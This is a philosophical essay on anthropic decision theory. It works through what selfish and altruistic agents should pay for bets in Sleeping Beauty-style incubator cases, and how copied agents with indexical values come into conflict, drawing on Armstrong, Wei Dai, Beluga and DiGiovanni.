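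## What each kind of agent should pay for a bet on the coin

The button helps one woman at the other's expense, so selfish and unselfish agents naturally treat it differently. The coupon gives both women in the tails world the same gain, yet writers argued for years about what a selfish woman should pay for it. Asking her for a price is more informative than asking for a probability. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) notes that asking only how likely heads is leaves her objective unspecified, and she can't tell how bad it would be to say 1/3 if the right answer were 1/2. The coupon fixes how much money is at stake, but whose money counts still depends on her values.

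### Armstrong's first answer

In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) held that a selfish woman should pay up to 1/2. He couldn't derive this price from the consistency principles he had used for altruists, because those apply only when all the copies share a goal. Instead he compared her to an average utilitarian who cares about nobody outside the rooms.

If everyone buys at price x, the average utilitarian's utility is −x after heads and 1 − x after tails, when two people each gain 1 − x. The selfish woman's utility is the same in each case, because she counts only her own gain. Armstrong proposed that if two situations involve the same linked decisions in the same circumstances, and each decision is worth the same to an agent in both, then agents who know this should choose alike in both. The average utilitarian pays up to 1/2, so by this principle the selfish woman should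 too.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai asked what happens if someone tells the selfish woman that she is in Room 1. In this version, the lone person after heads always goes into Room 1, so that room is occupied however the coin lands. Armstrong's method then seems to give her a price of 1/2 for a ticket on either side of the coin. If she learned that she was in Room 2, she would know the coin had landed tails and would pay up to 1 for the coupon. Her price for the coupon is 1/2 before she learns her room, so learning it can leave the price unchanged or raise it, but never lower it. Dai thought one of these prices had to be wrong, because otherwise a trader could guarantee that she loses money.

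He didn't list the trades, but three are enough:

1. Before she knows her room, she pays £0.49 for a ticket that pays £1 on heads.
2. She also pays £0.08 for a ticket that pays £0.40 if she is in Room 2. By the average utilitarian's calculation it is worth £0.10, because after tails one of the two women collects £0.40.
3. If she learns that she is in Room 1, she pays £0.49 for the coupon, which pays £1 on tails.

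She loses money in either room, even though every trade looked profitable to her when she made it. In Room 1 she has spent £1.06 and collects £1, so she loses £0.06. In Room 2 she has spent £0.57 and collects £0.40, so she loses £0.17.

Armstrong replied that learning her room changes what the woman wants as well as what she knows. Beforehand, her utility after tails was the average for the two women. Afterwards, it is the welfare of the woman in Room 1 alone. Suppose she plans in advance what to pay for a ticket on heads if she turns out to be in Room 1. She gains 1 − x after heads, and after tails there is only an even chance that she is the one who has to pay, so the plan is worth

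½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x/2) = ½ − ¾x,

and she plans to pay up to 2/3. Once she is in Room 1, she wants to pay only 1/2. Armstrong accepted that if she drops the plan, she may be open to exploitation. If she keeps to it, the three trades fail. By the same reasoning, the most she would plan to pay for the coupon in Room 1 is 1/3, so she turns down the third trade.

A guaranteed loss shows that something is wrong with the woman's combination of beliefs, values and way of deciding, but not which one is at fault. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* warns against using arguments from guaranteed losses to settle what people in Sleeping Beauty cases should believe. (*De se* means self-locating.) In this case, Armstrong attributes the loss to her values.

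Dai's second example involves no copies. Someone picks 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed, and tells the remaining one the opposite. If you are one of the 100 and you hear "heads", how much should you pay for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads?

The natural answer is up to 99 cents. Armstrong showed that an average utilitarian would agree. If everyone who hears "heads" buys, 99 people gain 1 − x each after heads and one person loses x after tails. The expected change in the average is

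½ × (99(1 − x) − x)/100,

which is positive when x is below 0.99. But Dai pointed out that a selfish agent, on the 2011 approach, averages only over the people who might be her, and those are the people who heard "heads". Their average gain is 1 − x after heads and their average loss is x after tails, which brings the price down to 50 cents. She would be ignoring very good evidence.

In general, such an agent changes her odds only when the evidence rules out her being anywhere in some possible world. If the universe is infinite and everything that can happen does happen somewhere, evidence never does this, so she never changes her odds. Armstrong tentatively answered that she should take account of how much more likely people are to hear "heads" when the coin has landed heads.

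This problem comes from averaging over possible selves, and it doesn't arise under either of Armstrong's later definitions of selfishness. All 100 bodies exist whichever way the coin lands. If a physically selfish person buys on hearing "heads", she gains 1 − x with probability ½ × 0.99 and loses x with probability ½ × 0.01, so she pays up to 99 cents. A psychologically selfish person pays the same, because she never has to substitute a double for herself.

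### When the coin decides who exists

Steiner, commenting under the same post, tested Armstrong's comparison with a game for ten people. A coin toss decides how many of them are "deciders": one after heads, nine after tails. A lone decider receives 100 for saying "yea" and 700 for saying "nay". Each of nine deciders receives 1,000 for "yea" and 700 for "nay". A selfish player has a one-in-ten chance of being a decider after heads and a nine-in-ten chance after tails. A policy of "yea" is therefore worth

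½ × 0.1 × 100 + ½ × 0.9 × 1,000 = 455,

while "nay" is worth 350.

Steiner expected an altruist to rank the two policies differently. Armstrong calculated that an average utilitarian also gets 455 and 350, and Steiner accepted the correction. The same ten people exist however the coin lands, and each is equally likely to be chosen, so a player's expected payoff equals the expected average.

Steiner's second example changes that. Toss a coin twice. Two heads create one person, and heads followed by tails creates nobody. If the first toss is tails, the machine creates one person whatever the second toss shows. As in the incubator, there are three people who might exist, one after heads and two after tails, and each of them would gain or lose the same amount. If the empty world counts for nothing, an average utilitarian now values buying at

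¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x,

and pays up to 2/3 instead of 1/2.

In response, Armstrong tightened his principle to require that the two situations have the same worlds with the same number of people in each. This preserved the price of 1/2, but a physically selfish agent in the incubator makes the same calculation as Steiner. Such an agent treats a heads world without its own body the way Steiner's average utilitarian treats an empty world.

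### Gnomes in the cells

Three years later, in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga analyzed the selfish woman's choice by imagining an adviser for her. Suppose a gnome is waiting in each cell before the toss. If a person appears in its cell, the gnome adopts that person's goals and recommends a price. The gnomes know no more than the people do about which cell is which.

A gnome faces four equally likely cases, since the coin can land heads or tails and the gnome can be in the first or second cell. Tails puts a person in both cells, while heads puts a person in only one. The gnome therefore sees a person in three of the four cases, two of them tails. A gnome that sees a person should assign tails a probability of 2/3 and tell a selfish person to pay up to 2/3.

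This reasoning raises no puzzle about self-location, because the gnome existed all along and knows which cell it means by "my cell". When a person appears there, the gnome learns an ordinary fact. Beluga saw no reason for the selfish person to reject the gnome's advice.

Armstrong suspected that the price depended on the gnome whose cell stays empty, so he changed only that gnome's preferences. If it hates the person in the other cell, gnomes deciding in advance will recommend buying the bet at any price below 1, because after heads its pleasure at that person's loss cancels the other gnome's regret. One commenter instead had each gnome adopt the goals of the nearest person, which brings the price back to 1/2.

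A single formula covers these variants. Let the gnome beside an empty cell value the other person's money at k times its face value. A recommendation to buy at x is then worth

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × (−kx) + ½ × (1 − x),

so the highest recommended price is 2/(3 + k). Beluga's gnome is indifferent, so k is 0 and the price is 2/3. The gnome that adopts the nearest person's goals has a k of 1, giving 1/2. The hater has a k of −1, giving 1.

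Armstrong also tried removing the spare gnome by letting the coin determine how many gnomes there are. This too gave 1/2, but Beluga replied that gnomes created after the toss are in the same position as the people, so we can learn nothing new about the people from them.

Beluga restricted which gnomes a person should listen to, because otherwise one might get any answer by choosing the right gnome. The gnome's utility must match the person's whenever the person exists and be constant whenever the person doesn't. The second condition excludes the hater and the gnome that follows the nearest person. lackofcheese similarly pointed out that the latter's advice depends on worlds the selfish person doesn't care about.

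These conditions are reasonable for someone who is indifferent to worlds where they don't exist. The conditions presuppose that indifference, so they can't be used to show that a selfish person must have it. The gnomes make the calculation easier to follow, but the value of k comes from the person they advise.

Armstrong had another reason for favouring 1/2. He sometimes modelled a selfish agent as an even mixture of a total utilitarian and a hater, since their attitudes to the other woman cancel after tails. Buying is worth 1 − 1.5x to the total utilitarian. After tails, the other woman's gain cancels the hater's own, so if the hater loses x after heads, buying is worth −0.5x to it. The average of the two values is 0.5 − x, so the selfish agent breaks even at a price of 1/2.

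This result also depends on the missing person. In Beluga's analysis, a hater who dislikes whoever is in the other cell should be pleased when that person exists alone and loses money. This expected gain equals the hater's expected loss in the other heads world, so buying is worth 0 to the hater overall. Half of 1 − 1.5x is 0.5 − 0.75x, which is 0 when x = 2/3, so the price goes back up to 2/3.

During the exchange, Armstrong identified what he had missed in his 2011 comparison. Replacing everyone's selfish utility with an average utilitarian one would leave each person's utility the same in every world where that person exists, but could change it in worlds where they don't. Updateless decision theory uses the utilities in both kinds of world. Armstrong then accepted both prices, each as right for a different selfish utility function.

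### One entry in a table

In 2017, Armstrong compared the utilities from Sleeping Beauty's point of view. In the table below, x is the price that everyone pays, and the last two rows follow from the others.

| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
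| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected utility of buying | | 1 − 1.5x | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − 0.75x | 0.5 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The two selfish columns differ only in the world where Snow White exists alone, which is why their prices differ.

The psychologically selfish column is the same as the average utilitarian one, so Armstrong's old comparison of selfish agents to average utilitarians was correct for psychologically selfish agents. It failed for the other kind of selfish agent because that agent is absent from one of the possible worlds.

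The total utilitarian and the physically selfish agent both pay up to 2/3. The total utilitarian counts two gains after tails, while the physically selfish agent counts one gain after tails and only half of the possible losses after heads. The selfish agent's expected utility is exactly half the total utilitarian's at every price, so the two always agree about whether to buy. An agent devoted to a cause has the same column as the total utilitarian.

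### How a total utilitarian can arrive at 4/5

A woman in one of the rooms knows that she exists. It seems natural for her to discard the worlds that don't contain her before she calculates anything. For a physically selfish agent this makes no difference. Discarding the world that contains only Snow White leaves probabilities of 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails, so buying is worth

⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × (1 − x) = ⅔ − x,

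and the price is still 2/3. The discarded world had the same utility whether or not anyone bought the coupon. There is also no second purchase to worry about, because she doesn't value the other woman's money.

A total utilitarian who takes the same step gets into trouble. She gives tails a probability of 2/3, then remembers that after tails the other woman will buy too. Buying now appears to be worth

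⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x) = (4 − 5x)/3,

and she pays up to 4/5.

At a price of £0.75, the people the incubator creates lose a combined £0.125 on average, even though each purchase looks good to the woman who makes it.

Beluga showed that the mistake does not depend on creating people. In the example, 1,000 total utilitarians are in separate rooms, and all of them exist from the start. A machine offers the coupon to one of them after heads and to two after tails. Anyone who receives an offer can correctly conclude that tails has a probability of 2/3. If she then also counts the other buyer's whole gain after tails, she arrives at a price of 4/5.

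Each gnome that sees a person rules out the heads world in which the person is in the other cell. Each possible loss after heads therefore enters only one gnome's calculation, while the joint gain after tails enters both in full. Added together, the two calculations give an expected gain of 4(1 − x) for every x of expected loss, so the bet breaks even at x = 4/5.

The total utilitarian can correct this in two ways. She can decide as she would have wanted to before the toss, with every world included, which makes buying worth 1 − 1.5x. Or she can discard the worlds without her and take credit for only half of the joint gain after tails, which makes buying worth ⅔ − x. Armstrong calls the second method "divided responsibility". Both methods give a price of ⅔.

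lackofcheese thought the first method needed some defence. Once a gnome has seen a person in its cell, it is true that things go better on average, from where the gnome now stands, if everyone buys at £0.75. The gnome expects a gain of about £0.08, and the heads world it has ruled out can't come back. lackofcheese argued that a gnome that reasons this way licenses every similar agent to do the same, and that all of them would do better if none did. This is persuasive for agents with a shared goal.

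A psychologically selfish agent also has to consider every world in the table, because her concern for a double can affect her choices only if she gives weight to a world she knows isn't actual. If Sleeping Beauty discards the world where Snow White is alone, she discards the only entry that distinguishes her from a physically selfish agent, and her price rises to 2/3.

### Learning the room number

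Armstrong's table has no room numbers, but we can easily add them and repeat Dai's test. As before, the lone person after heads is in Room 1. After tails, Sleeping Beauty is equally likely to be in either room.

Suppose that she is physically selfish and learns that she is in Room 1. The heads world that contains her and the tails world in which she is in Room 1 each started with a probability of 1/4, so buying is worth ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × (1 − x), and her price is 1/2. In Room 2 the coin must have landed tails, and her price is 1. Before she learned her room, she was in Room 1 in two of the three equally likely cases in which she exists. The average of her later prices is

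⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 1 = ⅔,

which is what she was willing to pay at the start. Her price falls on one piece of news and rises on the other by just the right amounts, so Dai's trader can't exploit her.

If she is psychologically selfish, she values the person in Room 1 after heads, whichever woman it is. After tails there is only an even chance that the person in Room 1 is Sleeping Beauty. A policy of buying in Room 1 is worth

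½ × (−x) + ¼ × (1 − x) = ¼ − ¾x,

so she pays up to 1/3 there, and up to 1 in Room 2. The person she values is in Room 1 with probability 3/4, and ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½. This agrees with her starting price too.

Both agents pass the test, but the psychologically selfish one behaves more oddly. The incubator always puts somebody in Room 1, so hearing "you are in Room 1" seems not to change the odds of the coin. The physically selfish woman treats the coin as fair, but the psychologically selfish woman bets as if heads were twice as likely as tails, as someone following the self-sampling assumption would. If she rejects these odds and raises her price to 1/2, she becomes vulnerable to Dai's three trades, as Armstrong's selfish agent was in 2011.

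### If heads always creates Jack

The price of 2/3 also depends on who might have existed after heads. In the 2014 discussion, heads was equally likely to create Jack or Roger. Let q be the chance that heads would create a particular man. If he is physically selfish and knows his own name, buying is worth

½ × q × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x),

and his price is 1/(1 + q). With q at 1/2, this is 2/3.

Suppose heads always creates Jack. Jack exists whichever way the coin lands, so his q is 1 and he pays up to 1/2. Roger exists only if the coin lands tails, so his q is 0. If he knows his name, he knows the coin landed tails, and he pays up to 1.

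A physically selfish man who doesn't know his name has two utility functions to consider. If he gives each an equal weight, buying is worth

½ × (½ − x) + ½ × (½ − ½x) = ½ − ¾x,

and he pays up to 2/3. This fits the later prices in the same way as before, since two of the three cases in which he exists make him Jack. But the equal weights are now an assumption about who he is, and different weights would give a different price.

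A psychologically selfish man does worse in this version. Before he learns his name, he pays up to 1/2, because Jack and Roger both count Jack's loss after heads as their own. Once he learns it, his limit stays at 1/2 if he is Jack and rises to 1 if he is Roger. It never falls, which is the pattern Dai objected to. He could avoid this by sticking to a plan he made before he knew his name, but if he is Jack, he would then be acting partly on Roger's preferences.

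The doubt about whether "Sleeping Beauty" and "Snow White" name two different possible people also affects this formula. If there is no fact about which of them would have been created had the coin landed heads, q is undefined, and the physically selfish price could be anything from 1/2 to 1.

### Mixed motives

Real people are seldom purely selfish or purely altruistic, and the price they should pay depends on their mixture of motives. Averaging the separate prices doesn't give the right price, because the bet has a larger range of utilities under some motives than others. Armstrong noted that the total utilitarian motive moves the price towards 2/3 more strongly than physical selfishness does, because its expected utility is twice as large. He didn't give prices for particular mixtures, but we can calculate them from the table.

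Suppose that a woman gives equal weight to total utilitarianism and psychological selfishness. Adding the two expected utilities gives

(1 − 1.5x) + (0.5 − x) = 1.5 − 2.5x,

so she pays up to 0.6. If she gives equal weight to physical and psychological selfishness instead, the sum is

(0.5 − 0.75x) + (0.5 − x) = 1 − 1.75x,

and she pays up to 4/7, or about 0.57. The halfway point between 1/2 and 2/3 is about 0.58, so one mixture lies above it and the other below. To reach 0.6 by mixing the two kinds of selfishness, she would have to give the physical kind twice the weight of the psychological kind.

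If Sleeping Beauty cares half as much about Snow White, in the world where Snow White is alone, as she would about herself, then k is 1/2 and the gnome formula also gives a price of 2/3.5, or 4/7. So someone who will pay at most £0.57 for the coupon might be undecided between two ideas of what she is, or she might have one settled idea on which a perfect copy counts half as much as she does.

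## What copying costs an agent that values only its own body

In the tails world, whatever one woman gains from the coupon, the other gains too, so their interests never conflict. In the comments under *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai described a choice where copies' interests do conflict. You are about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the two resulting people will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, an egoist would want the chooser to give the other person the 2 units. But the chooser will be an egoist too, and will take the 1 unit. Dai concluded that the egoist would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent before being copied.

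Dai considered an egoist whose utility depends on its perceptions. He didn't work out the case of an agent that values its own body, but we can do so with his numbers. The answer depends on how the copying works and who gets to choose.

### Who chooses, and whose welfare counts

Suppose the agent splits down the middle into two equal successors, like an Ebborian. The bodily formula doesn't determine which of them is the old body, so we have to assume that the agent values both equally before the split. Giving is then worth 2 to it and taking is worth 1. After the split, each successor uses "my welfare" to refer only to its own body, so the chooser takes the 1. The earlier agent should have been willing to sacrifice up to 1 unit to prevent this.

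Now suppose a scanner leaves the original body, b, where it was and builds a copy in the next room. Before the scan, a physically selfish agent values only b, and the original still does afterward. If the original is the chooser, it keeps the 1 unit, as the earlier agent wanted. If the copy is the chooser, the earlier agent wants it to give the 2 units away, because they would go to b. The copy won't, because it values only its own new body, which would get nothing.

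Finally, suppose a fair coin picks the chooser, and neither person can tell whether they are the original or the copy. If the chooser's policy is to take, b gets 1 when b is picked and nothing otherwise, which is worth 0.5 to the earlier agent. If the policy is to give, b gets 2 when the copy is picked and nothing otherwise, which is worth 1.

| Case | Value of taking to the earlier agent | Value of giving to the earlier agent |
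|---|---|---|
| Equal split, both successors valued | 1 | 2 |
| Scan, the original chooses | 1 | 0 |
| Scan, the copy chooses | 0 | 2 |
| Scan, a random chooser who can't tell which it is | 0.5 | 1 |

A selfish chooser that considers only its present position always takes the 1 unit, because whichever body it has, taking brings that body 1 and giving brings it nothing. The agent from before the copying approves of this choice only when the original makes it.

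### When both copies choose

The rivalry is easier to resolve if both people face the choice at once. Each gets 1 if both take and 2 if both give. If only one takes, the taker gets 3 and the giver gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each person does better by taking, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both gave.

Under causal decision theory, each copy treats the other's choice as fixed. Taking adds 1 to its own welfare either way, so both take and get 1 each. If they instead recognise that their decisions are linked, they see that either both will take or neither will, so neither takes and they get 2 each. Armstrong connects this with Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, in which agents who know they reason alike can use that knowledge to cooperate. The copies don't need to care about each other to do this. They don't need to bargain either,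 because identical agents who follow the same strategy can't expect to gain at each other's expense. Agents who differ may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating.

Armstrong also imagines a mystical brand that forces its wearers to cooperate with one another. A causal agent would refuse the brand. But Armstrong says that if the agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would clearly want all of them to wear every such brand they could get.

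That is true of an ancestor who values all its descendants. A physically selfish ancestor who is about to be scanned values only b. If neither person wears the brand, b gets 1, and if both do, b gets 2. The ancestor therefore prefers two brands to none, but it would most like the copy to give while the original takes, so that b gets 3. If only the original has a choice, the brand leaves b with nothing instead of 1.

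Linking decisions also doesn't help in Dai's original case, because there is only one decision. A chooser that knows it has been picked has no second decision to link to its own.

### Three ways to prevent the rivalry

Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can redefine it will be motivated to do so. He had explained why in 2014, using the example of a causal agent that values all its own future versions and no other copies. If somebody duplicates this agent, the best outcome by its current values is for the duplicates to cooperate and value each other equally. But if each duplicate has the agent's original kind of utility function, causal decision theory makes them rivals, which probably leaves both worse off. The agent therefore wants its future selves to have different selfish values from its own, because that would better serve its current values.

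He suggested three remedies. The agent can keep causal decision theory and commit itself in advance, it can switch to updateless decision theory, or it can adopt a selfish utility function that values all copies equally.

Selfish copies can have trouble committing to a decision in advance. Armstrong's 2017 paper lists several ways to commit, including leaving money in escrow, promising in public, changing one's own motives, and having oneself tied to the mast as Ulysses did. But his principle that an agent can commit itself to a future decision doesn't apply if the future copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Identical selfish copies have different preferences because each values only its own body. A copy can remember promising to give the 2 units away and still want to keep the 1.

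The agent therefore needs something stronger than a promise. Before the scan, it could leave a prize with a lawyer, which the copy can collect only if it gives. The prize must be worth more than the 1 unit the copy gives up and less than the 2 that b gains. With a prize of 1.5, b ends up with 0.5 and the copy with 1.5, so both do better than if the copy had taken the 1 unit. This assumes that welfare can be transferred between them like money. If it can, much of the loss in Dai's case comes from having no way to make a deal.

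The people in the incubator can't use this remedy at all, because no earlier self existed who could have hired the lawyer.

Updateless decision theory solves one of the scan cases but not another. When a coin picks the chooser, each body expects, before the toss, 0.5 if the policy is to take and 1 if it is to give. Both would choose giving, and an updateless chooser sticks to that policy even after learning that it has been picked. But if everyone knows from the start that the copy will choose, there is no such agreement, because taking is worth 1 to the new body and giving is worth nothing, however early we make the assessment. An updateless copy will still take if its utility function is about its own body. It will give only if it has kept the earlier agent's concern for b, and updateless decision theory doesn't determine which of these utility functions it has.

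If all the copies value each other equally, the chooser compares 1 with 2 and gives, which is what an agent facing an equal split wants. Dai later gave a reason to prefer this sort of remedy to a commitment, in the comments under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 post by Anthony DiGiovanni. An agent may not want to commit to a specific policy now, because its future self may have more computing power or otherwise be better placed to find the best choice. Changing what the future self values leaves it free to use those advantages.

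### Making the copy a servant

Armstrong's third remedy gives a physically selfish agent less than it could get. Before the scan, the agent values only b. If it makes itself copy-altruistic, the original will still be copy-altruistic after the scan, and will give the copy 2 units rather than keep 1 for itself. The copy won't always put b first either. If it must choose between 3 units for itself and 2 for the original, it will take the 3, because the total is higher.

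The agent does better if it makes the copy care only about the original. The copy then gives b the 2 units in both choices, and the original keeps looking after itself. In the scan cases, this always produces the result the earlier agent prefers. It works even for a chooser who can't tell which body it has. If that chooser values b and thinks it is equally likely to be either person, it values taking at 0.5 and giving at 1, just as the earlier agent did.

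Commenters under *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a LessWrong post by pallas, worked out the same idea using an agent D, who wants to be king of the universe and is about to enter a copying machine. If his goal is "I am king", his copy D2 will want the throne for itself. D should therefore change the goal to "D is king" before he goes in, so that D2 will help him. Another commenter had called the "I" in such goals a dangling identity-pointer, and argued that an agent should replace it with a fixed value for the same reason it should stop its goals from drifting over time.

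One objection was that D might come out of the machine as D2, and so would have arranged for somebody else to be king. This should worry an agent that expects to be equally present in both successors. A physically selfish D can answer that D2 has a different body, so nothing that happens to D2 is good or bad for him. But he can say this confidently only before the copying. If he wakes up afterwards and finds that he is D2, he may regret D's arrangement.

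In the notation of the pronoun and referent forms, the change replaces the rule F, which gives each body its own utility function, with the single function U_b. This narrows Armstrong's claim about instability to F, which is unstable under copying because an agent that follows it has a reason to stop its copies from following it. U_b is stable, since the original ranks worlds by b's welfare both before and after the scan. The copy becomes like the nurse who ranks worlds by her patient's welfare. It gives its own welfare no weight, so it is neither selfish nor copy-altruistic.

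The change also has drawbacks. In the copy, "my" refers to the new body, so to make a servant the agent needs a description that fits only the original body, b, such as "the body that walked into the scanner". Once b is dead and nothing can alter how well its life went, the servant has nothing left to want and would be indifferent to its own pain.

Armstrong called his three remedies "evolutionarily stable", which suggests testing how well different values spread. Suppose two groups of copies repeatedly choose between 3 for the chooser and 2 for one particular original. Copy-altruists collect 3 each time, while servants collect 2 for the original. If groups with more resources make more copies, the altruists will eventually outnumber the servants. A physically selfish founder would still choose servants, because the other group's success is worth nothing to b. The values that spread best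 can therefore differ from those a selfish agent would install.

### Why exponential discounting doesn't help

Armstrong added in 2014 that a selfish utility function is also stable with an exponential discount rate, but not with any other discount rate. Exponential discounting, which Orseau's teleporter problems also use, multiplies a benefit's weight by the same factor for each day of delay.

Suppose an agent that nobody copies can have 10 units on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.8, the later reward is always worth 1.2 times as much as the earlier one, because 15 × 0.8 = 12. The agent prefers to wait, and still does on day 10.

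Suppose the agent divides each benefit by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0, the rewards are worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and 15/12 = 1.25, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. On day 10, they are worth 10 and 15/2 = 7.5, so it takes the 10. The agent could have predicted this switch, and on day 0 it would have given up something to prevent it.

Armstrong's remark is correct for discount rates that depend only on the delay between now and the benefit. (An agent that doesn't discount also counts as exponential, with a daily factor of 1.) But an agent could attach its weights to calendar dates instead. If it always uses the weights from day 0, it will compare 0.91 with 1.25 on every later day and never change its mind, even though its discounting isn't exponential. Changes of mind come from "now" in the same way that the trouble in the copying cases comes from "me", and the agent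 can prevent both by replacing the indexical with whatever it currently refers to.

Exponential discounting does not resolve a conflict between copies. If both of Dai's rewards arrive ten days after the choice, a daily factor of 0.8 reduces the 1 unit to about 0.11 and the 2 units to about 0.21. The earlier agent still wants the other person to get the larger reward, but the chooser keeps the smaller one.

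### A button that creates a thousand copies

In the cases so far, the copying happens whatever the agent does, but in pallas's puzzle, the agent's choice determines whether there are any copies.

X sits at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", she gets 1 unit and the computer creates 1,000 simulated copies of her. If she presses "not sim", she gets 0.9 and the computer creates no copies. Each copy faces what looks like the same choice, but it gets 0.2 for pressing "sim" and 0.1 for pressing "not sim", and its choice creates nobody. X and any copies are egoists who reason identically, so they will all press the same button. You are at the computer and don't know whether you are X or a copy. Which button should you press?

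"Sim" seems obviously right. If you are X, it gives you 1 instead of 0.9, and if you are a copy, it gives you 0.2 instead of 0.1. But suppose that you decide to press it. There are then 1,001 people in your position, only one of them the original, so you should expect

(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.2)/1,001 = 201/1,001,

or about 0.2. If you decide on "not sim", there are no copies, so you must be X and will get 0.9. By this reasoning you should press "not sim", even though "sim" pays more to each person who might be sitting there.

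One commenter argued that the answer depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If it is psychological continuity, the simulated people have as good a claim to be you as the original, and you shouldn't press "sim". If it is physical continuity, pressing it lowers your expectations without making things worse for the person who presses it. The commenter compared this to erasing the strongest evidence of global warming from everyone's mind, which would make people expect a catastrophe less without making it less likely.

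The comparison suits a physically selfish agent because pressing a button can't change which body is its own. If X presses "sim", her body gets 1 instead of 0.9, and the thousand new bodies don't reduce that.

The strongest objection is that "sim" gives everyone more only in the way that taking both boxes does in Newcomb's problem. There, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. Taking both boxes brings a thousand more whatever is in the closed box, yet people who take both usually find the closed box empty. But in Newcomb's problem, people who take both boxes end up poorer than those who leave the thousand, whereas in pallas's puzzle, an original who presses "sim" gets 1 and one who presses "not sim" gets 0.9. "Not sim" looks better only because pressing it changes the group of people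 you might be.

We can see this by counting the same 1,001 bodies on both sides. Let C be the utility that a physically selfish copy gives to a world where its body never exists, and suppose you give equal weight to being each of the bodies. "Sim" is worth 201/1,001, as before. "Not sim" is worth

(0.9 + 1,000C)/1,001,

so "sim" is better as long as C is below 0.2001. If C is 0, "not sim" is worth less than 0.001. If a copy would rather not exist than live at 0.2, so that C is above 0.2, there is a real conflict between the copies, who want "not sim", and the original, who wants "sim".

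A copy-altruist who averages welfare gets the two figures that made the puzzle look hard, 0.2 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim". She should press "not sim", because creating a thousand people at 0.2 really does lower the average. A copy-altruist who adds up welfare compares 201 with 0.9 and presses "sim".

Another commenter suggested that X should first modify herself so that every copy will care only about the original X. She then presses "sim", and everyone's utility is 1, including that of the thousand copies, although each copy still receives only 0.2. The modification changes what the copies value but doesn't improve their welfare.

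### Is the conflict anybody's mistake?

When an earlier agent wants its copy to give and the copy takes, neither need be irrational. Paul Christiano argued in *Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency* (2022) that an agent's values may differ from one time to another, and that agents with different values can come into conflict even when all of them reason well.

DiGiovanni (2024) defends a similar view using two bets from the philosopher R. A. Briggs. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can accept a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening, she can accept another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. (A few extra pennies in each bet make it slightly favourable to her.) If she takes every bet, she loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands. Yet when she wakes up as a thirder, knowing that she will choose alike on both days and counting both days' winnings, the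 second bet is worth

⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0,

and the pennies make it worth taking.

DiGiovanni says that Beauty should commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet, if she can. If she can't, she does nothing wrong by taking the second when she wakes, because by then she thinks tails likely enough to make the bet worthwhile and can no longer make Sunday's decision. The trap works only if she cares about the money she wins at the other awakening. If she counts only what she wins today, the second bet is worth ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 5, or about −$3.33, and she turns it down.

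The same argument applies to Dai's copy. The earlier agent should bind the copy if it can. If nobody bound it, the copy is doing what is best for its own body, and the earlier agent's disappointment doesn't show that the copy made a mistake.

DiGiovanni goes further in an essay against treating consistency over time as a requirement of reason. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, on which you now and you tomorrow are separate decision-makers. A loss that builds up over time then results from two agents' decisions, and neither fully controls it. Forming an intention doesn't oblige your later self to carry it out, any more than declaring your support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

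Treating an ordinary person's earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers is controversial, because the later self shares most of the earlier one's values and remembers its plans. So DiGiovanni has to argue that differences in evidence are enough to separate them. The case is much easier to make for a physically selfish copy, which has a different body and therefore ranks worlds differently. One could reject Hedden's view about Monday and Tuesday and still accept that an original and its copy are two agents. DiGiovanni also objects to justifying a belief by what an earlier self would have wanted when no such self existed, as in the incubator.

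Some philosophers think that a bad sequence of choices is a sign of bad reasoning. According to one principle, you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Arif Ahmed has argued that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports a version for sequences of acts. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz replies that when an agent's preferences at different points aren't aligned, we should expect its choices not to add up to the best plan, just as in a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns.

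These replies are compatible with Armstrong's claim that selfish agents will want to redefine selfishness, because an agent can have good reason to change what its copies will value even if an unchanged copy can still be rational.

In his exchange with DiGiovanni, Dai argued that agents able to modify themselves will generally give up indexical values, so most of the agents who ever exist will descend from ones that did. He found it puzzling that, if indexical values are correct for us, hardly anyone else will have them. DiGiovanni answered that he didn't see why the rarity of such values should matter to what his own values are. This seems right as far as it goes, because how widely values spread depends on how well they survive copying and self-modification, and values can survive both without being correct.

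Dai then asked what should stop a person from acting as if an earlier self had bound them. Someone who decides to adopt an updateless view might think that they would have adopted it at fifteen if they had known about it, and that not doing so was a historical accident they can now correct. DiGiovanni replied that if most agents don't update on evidence about who and where they are, that is because their predecessors bound them not to, and no predecessor has bound him. He saw no mistake to correct from his present perspective. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to be able to lock in their values forever.

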